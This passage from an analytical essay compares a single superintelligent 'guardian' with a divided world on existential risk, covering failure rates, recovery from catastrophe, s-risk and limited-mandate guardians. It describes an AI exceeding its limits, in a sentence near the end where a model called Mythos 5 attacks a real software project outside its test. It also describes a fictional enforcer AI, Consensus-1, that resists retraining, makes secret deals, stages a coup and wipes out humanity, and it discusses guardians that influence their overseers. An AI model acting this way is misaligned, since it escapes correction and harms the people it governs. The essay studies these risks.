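Another possibility is to divide the guardian into several superintelligent systems that check one another, which Rost suggests could address the "catastrophic single point of failure". Five such systems acting by majority vote would still be a singleton, because their decisions would bind everyone, including the outvoted systems.

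If each member has a 1 percent chance per century of turning bad, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least three of the five turn bad in the same century is about 0.001 percent, well within what the running example allows. But if one failure in ten has a cause common to all five, such as a flaw in their shared training, common causes add 0.1 percentage points, a hundred times as much. The number of members therefore matters less than how differently their makers built them. A committee might also bargain over its disagreements, or split and fight, which would bring back the dangers of a multipolar world.

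### When stability helps

Preventing changes to a guardian's aims protects them from drift and capture, but it also prevents correction if the aims are wrong. If they are right, *g* falls towards the small risk from dangers the guardian cannot prevent.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the guardian's aims contain a hidden flaw that would soon lead to catastrophe. If its aims can never change, its total risk of failure stays at 5 percent. If people can revise its aims, suppose they repair four out of five such flaws in time, but the aims have a 0.1 percent chance per century of drifting into something terrible. The revisable guardian then has the lower total risk for about the first 41 centuries. If the chance of a hidden flaw is 20 percent, its total risk is lower for about 180 centuries.

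Permanently locking in a guardian is a poor choice for people who are unsure what its aims should be and care mainly about the next few thousand years. It looks better over hundreds of thousands of years, but only if they got the aims right. They could start with a revisable guardian and make its aims permanent later, but they would have to trust whoever made that decision and trust that the guardian had not already influenced those people.

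### Why history cannot supply the number

There is no historical record of guardians, only of governments. The rate at which states end is no better a guide to *g* than the fall of past hegemons, and most states that ended did so without an existential catastrophe. If states typically lasted two centuries, about 39 percent would end in any given century, which would be a very high value for *g*. The error-correction example gives a risk of almost zero because it leaves out nearly everything that could go wrong except copying mistakes.

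*Singleton* considers isolated societies as comparisons (Tokugawa Japan, parts of Chinese history, the heartland of the Roman Empire when it felt secure, and remote villages) and concludes that none fits very well. Tokugawa Japan lasted more than 250 years but fell within fifteen years of the arrival of American warships. The post also gives an informal impression that dictatorships are not very stable and that governments seldom take a severe turn for the worse after the first few generations of leaders. Both patterns would be encouraging if they held for a guardian, but they come from regimes whose leaders died and whose subjects could see other countries.

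Observing a real guardian would not quickly establish how safe it was. By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that its hazard rate *g* was below 0.1 percent a century would take about 300,000 years without a catastrophe, roughly as long as our species has existed. Anyone deciding whether to create a guardian would therefore have to estimate *g* from its design: how its makers specified its aims, how it revises itself, who can override it, and which safeguards could fail together.

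## How bad failure would be in each world

A guardian that fails a tenth as often as a divided world is ten times safer only if both kinds of failure are equally bad. The hazard rates *m* and *g* count only existential catastrophes, but most estimates of danger begin with a broader class of events, so someone has to judge how many of those events humanity would never recover from.

### From failures to permanent losses

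A failure can end in one of three ways. Civilization may recover, humanity may go extinct or survive only as a remnant that never rebuilds, or people may live on in a *permanent dystopia*, a bad world that they can never leave or reform. Only the first is not an existential catastrophe, and Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that this holds even if recovery takes many millennia. They cite Toby Ord's estimates of a 5 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years and a 0.1 percent chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war, which together imply that about one such war in 50 would be an existential catastrophe.

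The adjustment is a multiplication:

existential hazard = rate of failures × share of failures that are permanent

Suppose a divided world has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per century, and 5 percent of its catastrophes are permanent. Its existential risk is then 0.05 percent per century. A guardian with a 0.1 percent chance of failure per century, and half of its failures permanent, has the same existential risk. The guardian therefore doesn't reduce existential risk, even though its failure rate is nine-tenths lower, and it could never offset the risk of creating it.

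The two worlds would still differ greatly in their risk of recoverable catastrophe. Over 100 centuries, the divided world has a more than 60 percent chance of at least one such catastrophe, and the guardian's world has a 5 percent chance. The existential hazard doesn't count these catastrophes, but they give anyone who cares about billions of deaths for their own sake a reason to prefer the guardian.

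### Why a divided world tends to fail in parts

The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima and damaged or destroyed nine-tenths of its buildings. Within days a bank had reopened and a few trains were running, and within a decade the city had regained its population, according to A Happier World, a video series on the long-term future. Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan for help, but there would be no outside help if every region of the world failed together.

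Survivors are also safer when scattered. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez illustrated this in 2020 by imagining 8 million survivors of a global catastrophe living in separate groups, each with a 99 percent chance of dying out.

| People in each group | Number of groups | Chance that every group dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,000 | Almost zero |
| 10,000 | 800 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
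| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

The calculation treats the groups' fates as independent, and Rodriguez warns that any link between them makes the result too optimistic. With 800 groups, adding a 5 percent chance of something that kills all of them, such as a disease nobody can hide from, raises the chance of extinction from 1 in 3,000 to about 5 percent.

A guardian with bad aims would be this kind of danger. In the table, all the communities under it would count as a single group, however many there were.

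Even without a single ruler, countries in a multipolar world can come to depend on the same systems. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that dispersed populations make extinction hard to bring about, but that essential institutions may fail together if they rely on the same AI models and infrastructure. For example, two hostile countries could lose power on the same day if copies of one model ran both their grids. Manheim suggests that a certain kind of complexity makes societies fragile, and that this fragility may be inevitable.

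Some dangers would reach everyone even in a multipolar world. A misaligned superintelligence that defeated all its rivals would end such a world at once, and an engineered disease might come close. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament separately estimated the chance that a danger would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years and the chance that it would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the median answers for particular dangers, and *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the experts' totals. The last column divides one median by the other, so it is only a rough guide to what any one forecaster believed.

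| Danger, by 2100 | Who answered | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | AI specialists | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| All dangers | Superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 11% |
| All dangers | Experts | 20% | 6% | 30% |

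AI has by far the highest share of any single danger in the table. Some forecasters thought that even AI would have little reason to go to the effort of killing millions of people in remote places. Others thought it might make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of its work. These figures are the nearest thing to evidence about how often a guardian's failure would be permanent, but they cover AI disasters of every kind and leave out dystopias.

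The share of catastrophes that would be permanent is also very uncertain. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2008 survey at a conference on global catastrophes, where the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people by 2100 and a 2 percent chance that one would cause extinction. By those figures, one in five such pandemics would cause extinction, compared with one in 80 by the superforecasters' figures. In a divided world with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per century, the chance of a permanent one is 0.01 percent if 1 percent of catastrophes are permanent, and 0.3 percent if 30 percent are. The illustrative guardian, at 0.05 percent, would be more dangerous than the divided world in the first case and safer in the second.

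### Whether survivors would recover

Rodriguez examined three disasters and asked whether humanity would die out within about a generation. She thinks extinction would be exceedingly unlikely if half the world died but buildings, roads and climate were unharmed. She expects survivors would live on stored food for between a year and a decade while they learned to farm, hunt and fish, and that tens of millions could then survive indefinitely. If 90 percent died and a nuclear winter followed, she still thinks extinction would be very unlikely. If 99.99 percent died, leaving 800,000 people amid widespread destruction, she thinks extinction would be fairly unlikely, but she is less sure. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

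Repopulation itself may need only 100 to 1,000 people. The 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

The best evidence on the other side comes from stranded explorers. More than a hundred fit, well-supplied men of the Franklin expedition died in a part of the Arctic where the Inuit had lived for millennia, because the men lacked local skills. Rodriguez replies that one to two billion people today are subsistence farmers who already know how to feed themselves. That seems a good answer for a pandemic but a weaker one for a nuclear winter, which would ruin the conditions their skills depend on. She presents the work as a first step, and spent only five to ten hours on the section about surviving without modern food, water and power, using popular books and interviews. She also left out the possibility of a second disaster before the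 survivors recovered.

*Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor* suggests that islands such as Australia and New Zealand, where Ord also expects survivors, could keep a technological society going through a nuclear winter. *Why I'm less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand* disputes how far we can rely on this. Both arguments depend on the catastrophe sparing some countries, and a failed guardian would probably not spare any.

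Surviving a global collapse is easier than rebuilding after it. A Happier World, summarizing a chapter by the philosopher William MacAskill, notes that if 99 percent of people died, the 80 million survivors would match the world's population in 2500 BC, but would have machines to take apart and libraries to read. It expects them to industrialize again, perhaps over centuries. Its main concern is that people today are using up the coal that is easy to reach. Haydn Belfield, summarizing his chapter in *How Worlds Collapse*, similarly says that a collapse that leads to extinction and one that humanity never recovers from are both unlikely, though neither can be ruled out.

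*Irrecoverable collapse*, an essay on the EA Forum, is more pessimistic. It draws on work by Geruso and Spears and by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, who all argue that populations do not automatically grow. Geruso and Spears add that technological progress depends on population size. A small population might therefore stay small and poor. The essay also considers whether the Scientific Revolution was inevitable or lucky. If the survivors never rebuilt, and 99.9 percent of future lives were lost, the outcome would be almost as bad as extinction, and is probably more likely.

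The pessimists' case depends on recovery failing permanently, because a slow recovery would add little existential risk. Ord estimates the risk from natural disasters at one in 10,000 per century, so survivors who took 10,000 years to rebuild would face about a 1 percent risk from nature. The risk might be several times higher for a small population without technology, but recovery would still be likely if nothing else prevented it.

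A divided world could also directly reduce the share of catastrophes that are permanent. In the worked example, cutting that share from 5 percent to 2.5 percent would halve the existential hazard, just as preventing half the catastrophes would. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments could fund refuges designed to help civilization recover, if citizens came to want them. For now, the refuges would have to be on Earth. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), the writer Zach Weinersmith says the lowest estimate he found for a self-sufficient settlement on Mars was 100,000 people, and that a city underground or underwater would be much easier to build.

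### What a recovered world would be like

Belfield thinks the more important question is which political and ethical systems would dominate the world after recovery, since they could be much worse than today's. *Why I'm less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand* also argues that technological recovery is fairly likely in many cases, but that it is much harder to say whether democracy or the rejection of slavery would return.

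Opinions about nuclear war differ partly over whether its damage would be permanent. The physicist James Scouras says it is not an existential risk. A comment on the EA Forum post *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* argues that asking whether today's arsenals could kill everyone misses most of the danger, because a war could make a later catastrophe more likely by wrecking international cooperation and liberal democracy or leading to the use of biological weapons. On this view, some failures that look partial would be permanent.

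Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes *decisive* from *accumulative* risks. A decisive risk is the risk of one abrupt event that destroys humanity or its potential. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society, until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh developed the distinction for AI, but it applies to any series of disasters.

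A catastrophe that strikes while civilization is still recovering from an earlier one can be more likely to be permanent. Suppose that recovery takes ten centuries, that the chance of another catastrophe stays at 1 percent per century, and that a second one during the recovery has an even chance of being permanent. A second catastrophe would then interrupt about one recovery in ten. The share of catastrophes that lead to permanent loss would rise from 5 percent to about 9.5 percent, nearly doubling the divided world's existential hazard. The true increase may be smaller, because a broken civilization would have fewer dangerous laboratories, though it might inherit many weapons.

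Small failures could also accumulate under a guardian as its overseers lost the skill to notice them. Value erosion fits neither type well, since it could destroy what people care about without any final shock.

### A guardian that simply stops

Some of a guardian's failures might be harmless collapses that returned people to a divided world. If nine in ten failures were harmless, the existential hazard from the guardian in the worked example would be at most 0.01 percent a century, a fifth of the divided world's.

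The harm from losing the guardian would depend largely on what else it was doing. If it only watched for weapons, people might not notice its disappearance for a while. If it also ran the farms and power stations, everyone would lose food and electricity at once, and there would be no unaffected country to help.

A guardian's failure rate can be a misleading guide to existential risk, because good engineering can lower the rate without lowering the risk. Spare parts and error-correcting copies prevent breakdowns, which are mostly harmless, but they do not prevent wrong aims or capture. If the guardian's makers eliminated every harmless breakdown, its failure rate would fall from 0.1 to 0.05 percent a century, but the share of failures that are permanent would rise from 50 to 100 percent, and the existential hazard would stay the same.

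The makers could instead build the guardian to shut down whenever it detected a fault in itself or whenever its overseers failed to renew its authority. This would turn some permanent failures into harmless ones. It would also give an attacker an easy way to remove the world's protection, so the guardian would probably fail more often.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

In *The Precipice*, Ord divides permanent dystopias into three kinds according to who wants them. Nobody wants the first kind, but people cannot coordinate to escape it, as in a multipolar trap. In the second, a small group forces its will on everyone else. Caplan's guess of a 5 percent chance of a thousand-year tyranny concerns this kind. In the third, people want the world they have because a mistaken ideology has taken hold. Unwanted dystopias are more likely in a divided world and enforced ones are more likely under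 a guardian, while a mistaken ideology could take hold in either.

Many dystopias would still be better than extinction for the people in them. The worst would contain so much suffering that extinction would have been better. Researchers call the danger of such futures *s-risk*, short for suffering risk.

Under a single power, the obvious route to an outcome worse than extinction is a cruel ruler who controls the guardian and cannot die or lose office. A less obvious route is a small error in the guardian's design. A guardian that cared nothing for people would have little reason to keep them alive, but one that cared about them in a slightly wrong way might keep billions alive forever in conditions they hated. Better alignment could therefore reduce the chance of extinction but, until it was nearly perfect, increase the chance of something worse. Yudkowsky has argued that designers should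 avoid any system that a small error could turn into this second kind of guardian.

With several powers, the danger comes from threats. One superintelligence might threaten to create vast suffering unless another that cared about suffering gave way. If the victim refused, the threatener might carry out the threat to keep its reputation. Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, treats failures of bargaining between AI systems as a major source of s-risk. As a defense, Tobias Baumann proposes giving an AI a *surrogate goal*, something harmless that it also wants to protect, so that anyone threatening it would target that goal instead. This works only if the threatener believes the AI really cares about the surrogate goal.

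A guardian with no rivals is safe from threats of this kind unless it meets aliens. But a war between powers may end, and its victims may find refuge with a neutral power, whereas no outside power could stop a cruel guardian. It is hard to say which world has the larger s-risk. Even small chances matter to someone who regards such futures as far worse than extinction. If one permanent failure in 100 led to such a future, and that future counted as 100 times as bad as extinction, the expected harm from all permanent failures would roughly double.

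### How the ranking depends on what counts

To see how much the ranking depends on which outcomes one counts, suppose that two in every 100 catastrophes in the divided world end in extinction, two leave a remnant that never rebuilds, and one leads to permanent dystopia. Suppose also that five in every 100 guardian failures end in extinction and 45 in permanent dystopia. These shares are invented, but they match the totals in the worked example.

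| What one counts | Divided world, per century | Guardian, per century |
|---|---|---|
| Every failure, including those humanity recovers from | 1% | 0.1% |
| Extinction only | 0.02% | 0.005% |
| All permanent losses, as equally bad | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| All permanent losses, with dystopia twice as bad as extinction | 0.06% | 0.095% |

The guardian is ten times safer than the multipolar world in the top row, four times safer if only extinction matters, no safer if all lost potential counts equally, and worse if dystopia counts double. These comparisons leave out the risk of creating the guardian. If that risk were 10 percent, half of it were extinction, and only extinction counted, it would take about 340 centuries for the two worlds' cumulative risks to become equal.

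Sienicki and Sienicki count *permanent human disempowerment* as an existential outcome. They define it as people losing meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course, along with any realistic way of regaining it, even if they remain safe and prosperous. By this definition, a guardian that nobody could ever overrule would be an existential catastrophe from the day it took power, however well it behaved. They add that handing over decisions does not qualify as long as people keep real decision rights and can change the arrangement. A guardian under those conditions might therefore avoid existential catastrophe in this sense, while a multipolar world might not if its independent powers were all machines.

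The philosopher Derek Parfit held that extinction would be far worse than the deaths of 99 percent of people, because it would also prevent all future generations. The odds of recovering from a catastrophe therefore matter a great deal in practice, as 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* notes. Shulman and Thornley observe that many people do not share Parfit's concern for future generations, and that democratic governments cannot impose extreme burdens on their citizens for the sake of those generations. They recommend weighing catastrophes by their effects on people alive now.

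That standard changes the case for a guardian again. Ord's figures for nuclear war and engineered pandemics together give about an 8 percent chance over the next century of a catastrophe that Shulman and Thornley assume would kill at least five billion people, or roughly 400 million expected deaths. Creating a guardian would cause about as many expected deaths if it carried a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Even a guardian that prevented every such catastrophe would take about a century to offset the expected deaths from creating it, and nearly everyone who had faced that risk would be dead by then.

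## Guardians limited to policing a few technologies

A guardian with a *limited mandate* would have authority to prevent only named catastrophic technologies or acts, such as engineered pandemics, the use of nuclear weapons or the building of an unsafe rival superintelligence. It would leave everything else to people and their governments. Supporters hope this would provide most of the protection of a broader guardian with much less of the danger.

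### The proposals

Bostrom describes the least intrusive proposal, a nearly undetectable enforcer of background conditions. He does not say how it would find a hidden weapon or what it would do to whoever made it.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, gives more detail. His "AI Nanny" would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world and would command a huge number of robots. Its built-in goals would include these:

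- Never change its own goals, and never raise its own intelligence quickly.
- Hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- Help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity.
- Prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals.
- Avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
- Stay open to suggestions that it has misunderstood its goals.

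Goertzel argues that nobody can halt technological progress, that destruction keeps getting easier, and that people are losing the ability to monitor it. He thinks a Nanny would be much easier to build than a vastly superhuman AI that reliably served human values, and would give humanity time to work out how to build such an AI. He also rejects any permanent or very long ban on new technology, so his Nanny has to step down. His later article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* also considers a Nanny that would prevent superintelligence forever.

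The Nanny has a deadline and a limit on its intelligence, but its scope is broad. Its task of abolishing scarcity is enormous, and a rule against any technology that might interfere with that task could justify banning almost anything.

Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, considers only the danger of an AI that improves too quickly for anyone to intervene. If every AI project carries some risk of this, humanity's chance of survival keeps shrinking until something ends the period of risk. If the risk is 2 percent per project, the chance of survival falls below half by the 35th project. Dewey finds four kinds of strategy that could plausibly end the danger: international coordination, a "sovereign" AI that acts on its own authority, a project that uses AI to gain the power to stop others, and some other decisive technological advantage. A guardian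 whose only job was to stop dangerous AI projects would be a sovereign AI. Dewey also notes that many projects may be unable or unwilling to take safety precautions, so an agreement among the careful ones would not be enough.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, includes an AI that enforces a treaty in one of its two endings. In that ending, the United States has an aligned superintelligence and China has a misaligned one. The two systems jointly design Consensus-1, whose first duty is to enforce the treaty between the countries, regardless of later orders or attempts to retrain it. Both governments replace their AI chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. They don't have to find every old chip, because once most chips on both sides run Consensus-1, a government would have to defeat its own machines before it could attack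 the other country.

The public treaty is a decoy for a secret deal between the two AIs on how to divide the resources of space, which Consensus-1 also enforces. The White House knows about the secret deal, but Beijing does not. By about 2030 the AIs have organized a coup in China, and countries are joining a world government under American control. In the other ending, both original systems are misaligned, and Consensus-1 inherits their aims and wipes out humanity.

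In the story, Consensus-1 enforces its instructions faithfully, and the people it governs cannot check what those instructions are. A narrow mandate does not fix that weakness, though a story is not evidence about how likely either outcome is.

### What partial coverage is worth

Suppose the divided world runs a 1 percent risk per century. Of this, 0.8 points come from technologies on the guardian's list and 0.2 points come from dangers that nobody has foreseen. If the guardian prevents 90 percent of the listed danger, the remaining hazard rate is

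0.1 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.28 percent per century

Once the guardian is in place, humanity's chance of lasting 100 centuries is about 76 percent, compared with 37 percent in the divided world. These figures exclude the risk of creating the guardian and any danger the guardian itself adds.

Better enforcement could lower the rate only to 0.2 percent, and perfecting it would remove another 0.08 points. If people came to foresee half of the unforeseen dangers, adding those to the list of policed technologies would remove 0.09 points. Whoever runs a limited guardian will therefore always have a good reason to ask for a longer list.

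The split between 0.8 and 0.2 is invented, but Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* offer a comparison. For the next century, he puts the existential risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 10, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000. He puts the risk from unforeseen technologies at 1 in 30 and from other foreseen ones at 1 in 50. A list containing AI, pandemics and nuclear war would cover about 70 percent of these risks combined.

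That figure overstates the guardian's benefit, because much of the danger from AI may come from the first superintelligence, and humanity would have to survive that before a guardian could police anything. Without AI, the list covers about 38 percent of Ord's remaining risk. If a divided world faced a 1 percent risk per century, a guardian that prevented 90 percent of that share would leave about 0.66 percent.

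A fixed list also goes out of date. Suppose the total danger stays at 1 percent, but each century new, unlisted technologies replace a tenth of the listed danger. After ten centuries, the same guardian would leave a risk of about 0.75 percent.

### Nuclear inspectors and DNA screening

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. The job is narrow and measurable. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium, for example, as roughly the amount needed for one bomb.

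Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly visited places that governments had declared. Iraq used this gap to run a secret nuclear weapons program, which became clear only after it lost the Gulf War. In response to this failure, the agency expanded its mandate in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places in each country that accepts it.

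The agency cannot force anyone to comply. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Few people fear that the inspectors will take over the world, largely because they have no force. A guardian would have a similarly narrow job but also the force to carry it out, so the agency's good behavior is weak evidence of how a guardian would behave.

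Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against lists of dangerous sequences and refuse suspicious customers. This could stop an attacker who lacks the skill to make the DNA, and it needs no surveillance of anyone who isn't buying it. But much of the screening is voluntary, and an attacker needs only one careless supplier. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled their orders for disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus.

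A list of dangerous sequences has the same weakness as a list of dangerous technologies. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues (2025) used AI tools to redesign toxic proteins so that their DNA no longer resembled anything on the lists, and the screening software missed many of the new versions. After the researchers and the software's makers improved it, about 3 percent of the versions most likely to work still got through.

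### How much power a narrow job takes

A guardian that polices only a few technologies must still be able to overrule any state, so it arguably needs as much power as one with a broader mandate. If a great power decided to build a banned weapon, the guardian would have to defeat or disable that country's armed forces. It would also have to inspect every laboratory that might be making a pathogen, including many innocent ones. Goertzel concedes that his Nanny would need something like a world government. Either one party would install it without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do today.

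The best reply is that stopping something can take much less power than commanding people. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, summarizes it in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). In the scenario, governments give their AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons around 2040, once they are very sure those systems are aligned. Presidents and party leaders still make ordinary policy, but the AI refuses if one of them attempts a coup or orders a nuclear launch for no reason.

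An AI that can only refuse to launch missiles cannot conquer anyone with them. It would have to control every nuclear power's missiles, or it would leave one side defenseless. It would also need some protection against a government that tried to remove it and restore the old launch controls. That protection might require force, or only enough delay and warning for other countries to respond, as in Deudney's plan to restrain nuclear weapons without a world state.

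Whether a guardian with limited powers is enough depends on whether the dangerous technology has a bottleneck. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, and the most capable AI systems need huge numbers of advanced chips. Engineered pathogens have no comparable bottleneck, except perhaps synthetic DNA. Bottlenecks may also disappear. Alexander warns that as chips and algorithms improve, a university's computers may eventually be able to train a dangerous AI. If the computing power needed for a given system halved every year, a job that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years. A guardian that began by watching a few data centers would then have to watch thousands of ordinary buildings or fail to prevent the danger.

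### Verifying limits on AI

Governments might also limit AI without any guardian. In 2025 and 2026, several groups worked out how governments could check that their rivals kept to such limits.

*AI 2040* proposes a deal between the United States and China. In Alexander's account, the two countries would control the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because few companies design them and few factories make them. They would trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity that large data centers use. The group estimates that this would locate 98.5 percent of them. The countries would then move these chips to licensed data centers that both sides could audit. They would gradually raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities, then stop for some years at about the level of the best human experts while they worked on alignment.

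The planners assume that each side will cheat as much as it can, and calculate that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from the missing 1.5 percent of chips. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, describes a further safeguard called "mutually assured compute destruction", which would let the parties disable the big data centers if the deal collapsed. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen, speaking for the plan, says that development would then take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year". Despite the slowdown, the economy in the scenario still roughly doubles every year, and only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

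Counting chips does not reveal what researchers do with them, so AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspecting whole laboratories, which would let the two countries enforce much finer limits on research. An AI's capabilities are also harder to measure than a stock of missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls current assessments imprecise and often wrong, but suggests that more advanced AI could help monitor arms control and make governments' commitments binding.

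Other proposals would ban superintelligence outright. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* drafts such a ban, with provisions based on historical precedents. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a similar treaty, explains that even a ban with one purpose has to cover the whole world because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere.

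Governments have done far less. South Korea and China use similar thresholds, around 10^26 computing operations, to identify the most advanced models, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. Models above these thresholds get extra scrutiny, but the thresholds do not stop anyone from building them. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the Trump administration has chosen a voluntary approach and the European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk AI by 16 months.

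Before American and Chinese officials met in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, wrote that nobody should expect a treaty from the talks. The talks produced no treaty, but Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, Axios reported that month. IFP, another American think tank, wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, so that they exist if the two countries ever decide on limits.

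A treaty that worked would do much of a limited guardian's job for AI without creating a supreme machine. Its main disadvantage is that governments can leave it. If a treaty has a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it has only a 36 percent chance of lasting 20 years. Alexander makes a similar point with the New START treaty and the nuclear deal with Iran, and this is why the planners want to finish their work within a decade or two. No government could withdraw from a machine enforcer, which makes it attractive but would also make a mistake in its design very hard to undo.

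### Dangers that nobody listed

Defenders of a short list of policed technologies can point out that people foresaw the worst dangers of the last century some time in advance. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction twelve years before Hiroshima, and people worried about superintelligence decades before anyone could build it. Under a limited guardian, scientists could still look for new dangers and governments could still debate them, so people could add to the list in time.

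Governments may get less warning of dangerous technologies in future. If AI systems produced a century's worth of inventions in a decade, they would have a tenth of the time to notice each danger and agree on what to do. A list of technologies to police also cannot include the accidents that Bostrom classes as Type-0 vulnerabilities, which come without warning because nobody expects them.

The makers could instead define the mandate by the outcomes to prevent, for example by telling the guardian to stop anything that could kill a billion people. This would cover unforeseen technologies, but the guardian would have to judge which research might eventually lead to such a disaster. Almost any powerful science could, so the guardian's authority would have no clear limit.

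One compromise would let the guardian freeze an unlisted technology for one year. The freeze would end automatically unless governments voted to extend it, and the guardian could not freeze the same technology twice. This would give people time to respond to a sudden discovery while leaving the lasting decision to them. It would do little good if governments could not agree within the year, or if the guardian could persuade them of anything.

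### How a mandate grows and who may change it

Goertzel thinks people are wrong to expect a machine to want more power. He argues that the saying "power corrupts" describes human psychology, and that an AI built to pursue certain goals has no reason to become greedy.

A guardian's mandate can grow even if the guardian does not seek power for its own sake. One that is serious about preventing engineered pandemics has reason to control laboratories, then the sale of equipment, then perhaps travel and scientific publishing, since each step could lower the risk a little further. People may also demand that it do more after a disaster it had no authority to prevent. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and that another catastrophe could speed up the creation of a singleton.

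Total risk depends partly on whether a limited guardian could grow into a bad general one. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance per century that the guardian, or somebody who controls it, turns the narrow mandate into general rule. If one in ten such rulers is bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe, this adds about 0.2 percentage points to the total hazard rate, raising it from 0.28 to 0.48 percent per century.

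The makers could keep the mandate from growing by making it impossible to change, as the designers of Consensus-1 do. Then nobody could add a new danger to the list or correct a badly worded item. Goertzel answers only "Oops" when he imagines a critic asking what would happen if people found a fatal flaw in the Nanny just after switching it on.

If people can amend the mandate, the voting rule matters a great deal. Suppose seven independent bodies vote on each change, and each has a 90 percent chance of approving a needed change and a 10 percent chance of approving a harmful one.

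| Votes required | Needed change passes | Harmful change passes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 99.7% | 1 in 370 |
| 5 of 7 | 97% | 1 in 5,700 |
| 7 of 7 | 48% | 1 in 10 million |

Unanimity almost eliminates harmful changes, but it also blocks about half of the useful ones. Real governments would probably do worse, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences work by consensus and have failed three times in a row. The seven bodies would also have to be independent, because the number of votes would offer little protection if the guardian could influence them all at once.

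A deadline is another safeguard. Goertzel's Nanny gives up power after 200 years, but if nobody knew by then how to build a safe successor, he would consider restarting it for another couple of centuries. People who had lived safely under it for eight generations might well keep renewing it, so a limited guardian could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

### Whether a narrow aim is a safer one

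A narrow aim should be easier to specify. A guardian that only prevents nuclear launches would not need a theory of the good life, and its makers could test it on millions of simulated launch orders to see whether it refused the right ones. Such a guardian could also be less intelligent, which would make it easier to understand and correct. *AI 2040* keeps its AI systems at about the level of the best human experts for years because, in Alexander's account, today's alignment methods might still mostly work on them, and guards and monitoring could contain them if those methods failed.

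According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argue that programming a safe Nanny would mean solving most or all of the problems involved in programming a friendly superintelligence. For example, a guardian told to prevent pandemics and leave everything else alone could not fully obey, because stopping a pandemic always affects other things, such as trade, privacy and people's freedom to travel. The guardian would have to know how much interference people would accept, which depends on most of what they value. Without that knowledge, it might prevent pandemics by keeping everyone apart forever.

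Goertzel replies that the hardest part of friendly AI is keeping its goals stable while it rewrites itself and becomes vastly more intelligent. A Nanny that is not allowed to rewrite itself avoids this problem. The argument holds as long as the Nanny stays more capable than anyone it has to stop. If a rival improved itself without this restriction, the Nanny would have to catch it before the rival surpassed it.

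Whether a narrow aim makes a guardian safer probably depends on how the guardian does its job. Vetoing missile launches is almost mechanical, and a narrow aim makes a guardian with that job much safer. Finding hidden laboratories around the world requires open-ended planning, so a mandate that is narrow on paper may not limit what the guardian does. Mythos 5 had a narrow task in its cybersecurity test but still attacked a real software project outside the simulation.

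### When a limited guardian would be the best choice

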